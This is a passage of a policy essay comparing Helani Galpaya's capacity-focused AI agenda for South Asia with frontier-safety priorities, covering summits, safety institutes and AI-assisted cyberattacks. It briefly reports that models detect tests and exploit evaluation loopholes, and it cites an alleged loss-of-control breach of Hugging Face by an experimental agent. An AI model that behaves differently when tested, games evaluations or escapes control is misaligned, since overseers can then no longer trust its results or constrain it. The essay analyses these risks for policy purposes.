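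She is also wary of laws that governments copy from abroad. She wrote in her April 2023 notes that some countries adopted rules based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to help their outsourcing industries grow, but did not develop the skills or provide the budget for a working data protection authority. Such a law may reassure foreign clients while doing little for citizens. Governments enforce copied speech laws too readily. She said South Asian countries were adopting laws on hate speech and disinformation modelled on those of Germany or Singapore, and that in less democratic states such laws put people in jail.

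Her view that the original laws come from countries with adequate checks on power is more convincing for Germany than for Singapore, where a 2019 law on online falsehoods lets ministers themselves order corrections. But her general point does not depend on Singapore, because a law relies on courts, regulators and budgets that a government cannot copy along with the text. A country that adopted the EU's AI Act would have the same problem if it had no one able to inspect an AI system.

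### Small models and shared goods

Galpaya gave her most specific advice on AI capacity in New Delhi on 1 June 2026, at the launch of a report on India's digital economy. India is investing in the chips and computing power that AI runs on, as well as in applications. According to LIRNEasia (2026), she said this approach may be unrealistic for Asian countries with fewer resources, many of which might gain most from applications and small models built for a local purpose.

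The differences between India and its neighbours support her. Cai and Guan note that India can use its large home market and digital public infrastructure, such as national payment systems, to gain influence over AI, while small island states have nothing comparable. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* finds that the conditions for benefiting from AI are often missing in the region, particularly outside India. Even in India, only about 23% of formal firms use AI, compared with 43% in the United States. The Bank's October update reaches much the same conclusion as Galpaya, that the best way for most of the region to benefit from AI is to adopt it and adapt it to local conditions, including through small applications.

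She also proposed that countries provide "public goods" to help local AI developers. Economists use the term for things that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can be shut out. Her examples were:

- open language resources, such as collections of text that anyone can use to train or adapt a model;
- low-cost services for testing models and vouching for their quality;
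- a public data repository.

Language resources fit the definition of a public good well. A company in Colombo has little reason to pay for a large Sinhala dataset that its competitors could then use, so public money makes sense. Testing fits less well because each test takes staff and computing time, and a small developer still needs somebody to pay for it every year. Publishing a standard set of test questions would be cheaper and closer to a public good.

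But openness can hurt local firms. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, co-founder of the technology company Lesan, argued on a panel with Galpaya in Bonn two years earlier that when small firms make their technology open, larger companies use the data to improve their own models. Speakers of a local language may benefit if a foreign model learns it better, but the local firm may lose its main advantage.

The third proposal relates to her earlier complaint about government data. At RightsCon she said that people debating private data monopolies overlook how much data governments now collect on citizens as they digitalise. This data often stays inside individual agencies, where neither innovators nor civil society groups can use it (LIRNEasia). A public repository could open some of it. But a government that shares personal records more widely needs a strong data protection authority, which she says some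 countries have failed to fund. It would be safer to start with data that does not identify anyone, such as weather records, maps and crop prices.

She does not think community schemes, in which a group governs its own data, can replace national systems. She accepted that they suit some kinds of data, but said that many communities lack the resources to run them and that communities can exclude people. She warned against "fetishizing community approaches" and favoured national and cross-border systems that work together under strong regulation. Her view is sensible for health or tax records, which are useful partly because they cover everyone. It is less persuasive where a minority has good reason to distrust the state, which seems fairly common in the region, judging by her own account of its governments.

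### The case for national computing capacity

There is a reasonable case against Galpaya's advice on computing. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists four things countries need to benefit fully from AI: internet access, enough computing power, local data and digital skills. Cai and Guan go further and call infrastructure the first barrier to governing AI. They count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6% of the American total. In their view, including developing countries properly means enabling them to evaluate models, regulate what they buy, build datasets and access computing power. Galpaya's shared goods would help with datasets and evaluation, but not computing power.

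Her advice also conflicts somewhat with her argument about who profits. If most of the value goes to the companies that control models and platforms, a country that specialises in applications will work in the part of the industry that earns the least. It may also become dependent on foreign models. A clinic that builds its service on one has few options if the owner raises the price, withdraws the model or has to obey a new export rule. The summary of her June remarks does not mention this risk.

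A national data centre would not remove this dependence, though. A poor country would still import the chips, and probably run foreign models on them. Small models may reduce dependence if developers can download them and run them on modest local machines, since the owner cannot easily take back a copy, but a small application that sends every request to a company abroad would not. Cai and Guan also recommend contract terms that let a country change suppliers, which would be useful protection against Chinese as well as American companies.

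Countries can also share computing power. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* reports that Britain is investing in a public AI computing cluster at the University of Cape Town because African researchers face high costs and limited access. The World Bank's October update treats local data centres as one way to secure computing power, which leaves room for renting or sharing it. For most small countries in South Asia, Galpaya's priorities seem right, with some shared computing added so that researchers can adapt and test models themselves. The case for national capacity is stronger where a government needs to process sensitive records at home or has cheap, reliable electricity.

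### The Asia AI4D Observatory

Some of this work has begun at the Asia AI4D Observatory, which LIRNEasia launched in February 2026 with the East-West Management Institute, JustJobs Network and EngageMedia. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain fund it through a wider programme, Artificial Intelligence for Development, which has 100 million Canadian dollars, according to IDRC's *Combatting inequality*. IDRC's *Asia AI4D Observatory* gives the observatory's budget as just under 3 million Canadian dollars over 36 months. That is about a million a year for research and training across South and Southeast Asia, and would not buy much computing power.

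LIRNEasia (2026) describes plans to compare countries' progress, map each country's resources, such as data, computing power and skills, and collect examples of responsible AI in use. The partners also intend to train officials, advise governments and include the views of women, people with disabilities and Indigenous communities. Most of the policy work and training will come in the second and third years.

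In July 2026 LIRNEasia reported only preliminary research, consisting of mapping studies and a review of existing AI indexes, about what one would expect five months after a launch. The plans overlap only partly with the shared goods Galpaya proposed a month earlier. They include a collection of AI use cases but no public data repository, and do not mention building language datasets. The closest match is a framework for evaluating AI innovations, due in the first year, which could be the basis for a low-cost testing service if somebody pays to run it.

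## How her priorities compare with agendas focused on frontier AI

Galpaya talks mostly about jobs, profits and weak institutions, while much of the international debate is about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build these models. People who put the dangers first want to prevent harms that may be rare but could be very severe. Several governments that share this concern have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

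### The case for putting frontier risks first

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the main official review of the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute helps run its secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, including India, Kenya and Nigeria but not Sri Lanka. The report makes no policy recommendations, so the case for a safety-first agenda has to rely on more than its findings.

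Misuse is the best-documented danger. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An epidemic that began this way would spread beyond the countries that build AI.

The safety report also covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. According to the report, AI systems were not yet capable of this, but its evidence stops in December 2025. According to Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 "loss-of-control incidents", including a July breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An incident that a company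 manages to stop doesn't meet the safety report's definition, but the lawsuit makes it harder to treat the risk as purely speculative.

Testing AI models before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Both problems strengthen the case for public testers with expert staff and early access to models. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

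Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies attempt it, and only a few governments have much power over them. In 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government later had OpenAI limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model. A General Assembly resolution could not have done this. If severe harm could come within months, an agreement between the US, China and a few other governments might well protect Sri Lankans better than a slow process in which Sri Lanka has a vote. This is probably the best argument against making wide participation the priority.

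### From "safety" to "impact"

The AI summits began with this agenda. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and gave misuse, control and cybersecurity as examples. They also recognised concerns about fairness, privacy and human rights, and commissioned the safety report. In Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and 12 companies published or updated such plans in 2025. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement.

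By the New Delhi summit, Nidhi Singh said, the emphasis had shifted from existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and frontier safety towards economic opportunity. She was interviewing Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of very few people to have attended all four summits, for a Carnegie Endowment podcast.

The AI Impact Summit declaration fits that description. One of its seven pillars concerns secure and trusted AI, but the words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear anywhere in the declaration. The governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, and welcomed a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. They said more about capacity, including affordable access to AI resources, AI literacy, retraining for workers and training for public officials. This is closer to Galpaya's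 priorities, but the declaration commits no money.

Singh and Ravindran (2026), in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, reject the claim that India set aside frontier risks. Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, has a point, because the summit covered more than its declaration. At one panel, governments and experts discussed a multilateral agreement on "red lines", or limits for unacceptable risks, and how to enforce them. Anita Gurumurthy, who heads the Indian group IT for Change, spoke there, according to the group's *Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines* (2026).

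In the separate New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop benchmarks in many languages, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Both could be useful to a country like Sri Lanka, but neither deals with weapons or loss of control. Many people in New Delhi evidently still cared about frontier safety, but their governments left it out of the text they endorsed.

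### Safety institutes for the Global South

On 6 November 2025, three months before the summit, Galpaya took part in a panel discussion of what safety institutes could do for developing countries. It was the main panel at "Operationalising AI Safety", an event for about 100 people in New Delhi, hosted by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. The panel discussed what AI safety involves and how to put it into practice, particularly through safety institutes, according to LIRNEasia (2025). Her colleague Merl Chandana spoke at a separate roundtable on AI safety in the Global South. LIRNEasia does not report what Galpaya argued, and no recording or other account has turned up, so it is unknown whether she wants such institutes.

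The organisers launched a report at the event, the Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*. It compares the structure, aims and functions of existing and planned institutes in 11 jurisdictions, including India, Brazil, Kenya and China. The authors warn that developing countries may not be able to copy the existing institutes, because they have less money and face local problems such as bias and low digital literacy. They propose that:

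- companies, civil society and other groups share in governing the institutes;
- the Global South gets more representation in international work on AI safety;
- governments allocate scarce technical and financial resources strategically.

They also worry that a general shift from safety towards innovation could harm countries that are only now setting up an institute.

Most developing countries have little existing capacity for AI safety work. In September 2025, Africa had no dedicated AI safety institute or policy centre, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025). Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said in New Delhi that many countries are unlikely to have their own institute in the near term. She argued that civil society groups can do part of an institute's work because they see how AI systems behave in real use.

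This is the idea behind the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which her group and four partners launched at the summit on 20 February 2026. The network brings together research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its five first-year projects cover multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms for incident reporting, guidance on government procurement, better evaluation methods, and tests of AI systems that provide health information. The procurement guidance may be the most practical of these, because a health ministry that cannot regulate a foreign developer can still refuse to buy a product that fails a test in the local language.

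The network can collect evidence and lobby, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at Cognizant, said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Good evidence from Malawi or Sri Lanka will not change that unless a government or a large customer acts on it.

### Harms, responsibility, evidence and decisions

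Galpaya has not published a comparison of her own, so much of the contrast between the two agendas is inference.

| Question | Frontier safety agenda | Galpaya | Basis for her position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms come first? | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Unequal gains, disrupted work, misinformation, repressive speech laws | She named these harms; that she ranks them above frontier risks is inference |
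| Who is responsible? | Mainly the developers of the most capable models | Dominant companies, and governments that abuse or neglect their powers | Her words on platforms and states; applying them to model developers is inference |
| What evidence counts? | Tests of models, laboratory studies, forecasts | Data on how people work and how institutions perform locally | Her words on job exposure; applying them to safety tests is inference |
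| Who decides? | Developers and the few governments with power over them | More governments, smaller companies and civil society groups | Her words on internet governance; applying them to frontier AI is inference |

The ranking of harms is the least certain of these comparisons. Other people in the Global South have been more explicit than Galpaya. Tewari and Hickok (2026) report in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* that many participants at a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 said safety is first about harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. A speaker on the Pacific islands at a Brookings event (2025) called the safety movement "a form of technological theology" that ignores present harms. Galpaya has said nothing this hostile on record, and not all Southern researchers agree with it. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About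 Highly Capable AI*, whose lead author is Cecil Abungu, coordinator of the ILINA Program, makes the opposite case.

The safety report also covers some of her concerns, including effects on jobs. But the 2026 edition has a narrower scope, intended to complement other work, including that of the UN panel. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. This is a sensible division of labour between experts, but a minister who reads only one report could get an incomplete picture.

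Galpaya differs from a safety agenda on responsibility because she distrusts governments, while a safety agenda relies on states to restrain companies. Her distrust is also a reason to be careful about where a government puts a safety institute. In a country with weak courts, a testing body inside a security ministry could end up helping with surveillance.

The two sides are closer on who should make decisions than they appear in the table. Encode Justice (2025), a youth organisation, argues that safety rules work better if the Global South helps to make them, because companies could otherwise exploit countries with weaker rules. The argument is stronger for selling and operating AI systems than for building frontier models, since few countries beyond those where frontier models are now built have enough computing power to host that work.

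### What laboratory tests can miss

Galpaya objects to job estimates that assume American tasks, and there is a similar objection to safety testing. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission, the government programme behind the summit, said that developers mostly evaluate models on English benchmarks, while India has 22 official languages. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave a medical example. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency.

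The same error rate can cause much more harm where institutions are weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives 10,000 pieces of medical advice at a hospital and another 10,000 at a rural clinic, and that 100 are dangerous in each place. The hospital's pharmacists and senior doctors catch 95 of the errors, so five reach patients. The clinic's one overworked nurse catches 20, so 80 reach patients. The model would get the same score in a laboratory test, even though 16 times as many patients would receive dangerous advice at the clinic.

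The safety report accepts much of this. It finds that models perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Language gaps may also matter for frontier risks, because someone who wants help with an attack could ask in Sinhala if a model's safeguards are weaker in Sinhala than in English.

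Local testing also has limits. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and Masakhane works on 50. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, asked how careful work with communities could affordably extend to thousands of languages. Nobody had a good answer, so testers will have to start with the languages and uses in which a failure would hurt the most people.

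### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks are a good test of the opposite claim, that frontier risks also reach countries that build no frontier models. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). In early November British officials reported a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

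That changed within three weeks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers use AI agents to run software that security teams designed to test their own defences. The agents search exhaustively and cost little. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

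This supports an important point in the frontier agenda, that countries are mistaken to consider frontier AI somebody else's problem. An attacker with an AI agent can find a weakness in a Colombo hospital's network whether or not the hospital uses AI or its country develops it.

But the details of the attacks also support Galpaya's emphasis on capacity. The NCSC found that attackers often use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. Testing by the British or American government before a frontier release would do little about a capable open model already in circulation. The weaknesses are not new, and the agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also fairly easy to detect for now, because the tools generate a lot of conspicuous network activity. Countries therefore need people who update software, remove forgotten passwords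 and watch for intruders, and poor countries have too few of them.

The evidence is much better for Britain than for South Asia. Daily FT's *From weaponised AI to boardroom accountability* (2026) reports that technology and regulatory experts in Sri Lanka have warned businesses about increasingly autonomous attacks, but these warnings do not show how many attacks have occurred. Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, SLCERT, has reported an increase in AI-generated videos promoting financial scams. Daily FT's *SLCERT warns of AI deepfake investment scams* (2026) reports that the team had counted 360 complaints of cyber-related financial fraud partway through 2026. That figure includes fraud that did not involve AI, and many victims probably never complain.

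Galpaya's institute has begun to discuss these dangers in public. Chandana spoke about the Hugging Face breach on Sri Lankan television in August, according to LIRNEasia's *AI Safety Archives*. The institute says somebody "manipulated" an experimental OpenAI agent into attacking, whereas California counts the breach as a loss of control. The difference matters for policy because better security against outsiders would help prevent manipulation but might not stop an agent that nobody directed to attack. Either way, such a breach could affect the small developers Galpaya wants to support, because many of them download their models from Hugging Face.

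### Shared needs and competing claims

Both agendas require people who can test AI systems, officials who understand the results, a way to report incidents, and secure public networks. SLCERT has set up a laboratory to analyse malicious software and look for threats to government institutions, according to Daily FT's *CERT launches cyber threat lab to secure Govt. institutions* (2026). The laboratory builds capacity in Galpaya's sense and is also a defence against misuse of frontier AI. Tewari and Hickok report a similar overlap at the New Delhi meeting, where participants wanted shared testing, incident reporting, support for national safety institutes, and safety requirements in procurement.

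The agendas compete when the same few specialists or the same grant must serve both. A small country might have a dozen people able to evaluate a large model. If they spend the year checking whether it can help make a weapon, nobody checks the chatbot that advises farmers. The Asia AI4D Observatory's budget would not pay for both. Attention is scarce too. Ravindran pointed out that several safety networks were starting at once, including in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate instead of competing.

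Countries can sensibly divide the testing according to which results also apply elsewhere. A model's knowledge of pathogens is much the same in Colombo as in London, so Sri Lanka gains little by repeating a thorough test done elsewhere in English, beyond some extra checks that the safeguards hold in other languages. Testing medical advice in Sinhala and Tamil requires people who know the languages and the clinics, and no institute in London is likely to do that work. Countries can share warnings and tools to defend against cyberattacks, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers are stronger together, but each country still has to secure its own systems.

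This arrangement would work only if the large institutes shared their results with countries outside their circle, and few Southern governments can insist on that. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in February that his country was the only one from the Global South among the international AI safety institutes. Restricted releases raise the same problem. When the US government limits a model with strong cyber skills to trusted partners, it keeps the model from attackers, but it also decides which defenders can first use it to find their own weaknesses, and a computer emergency team in Colombo is unlikely to get early access.
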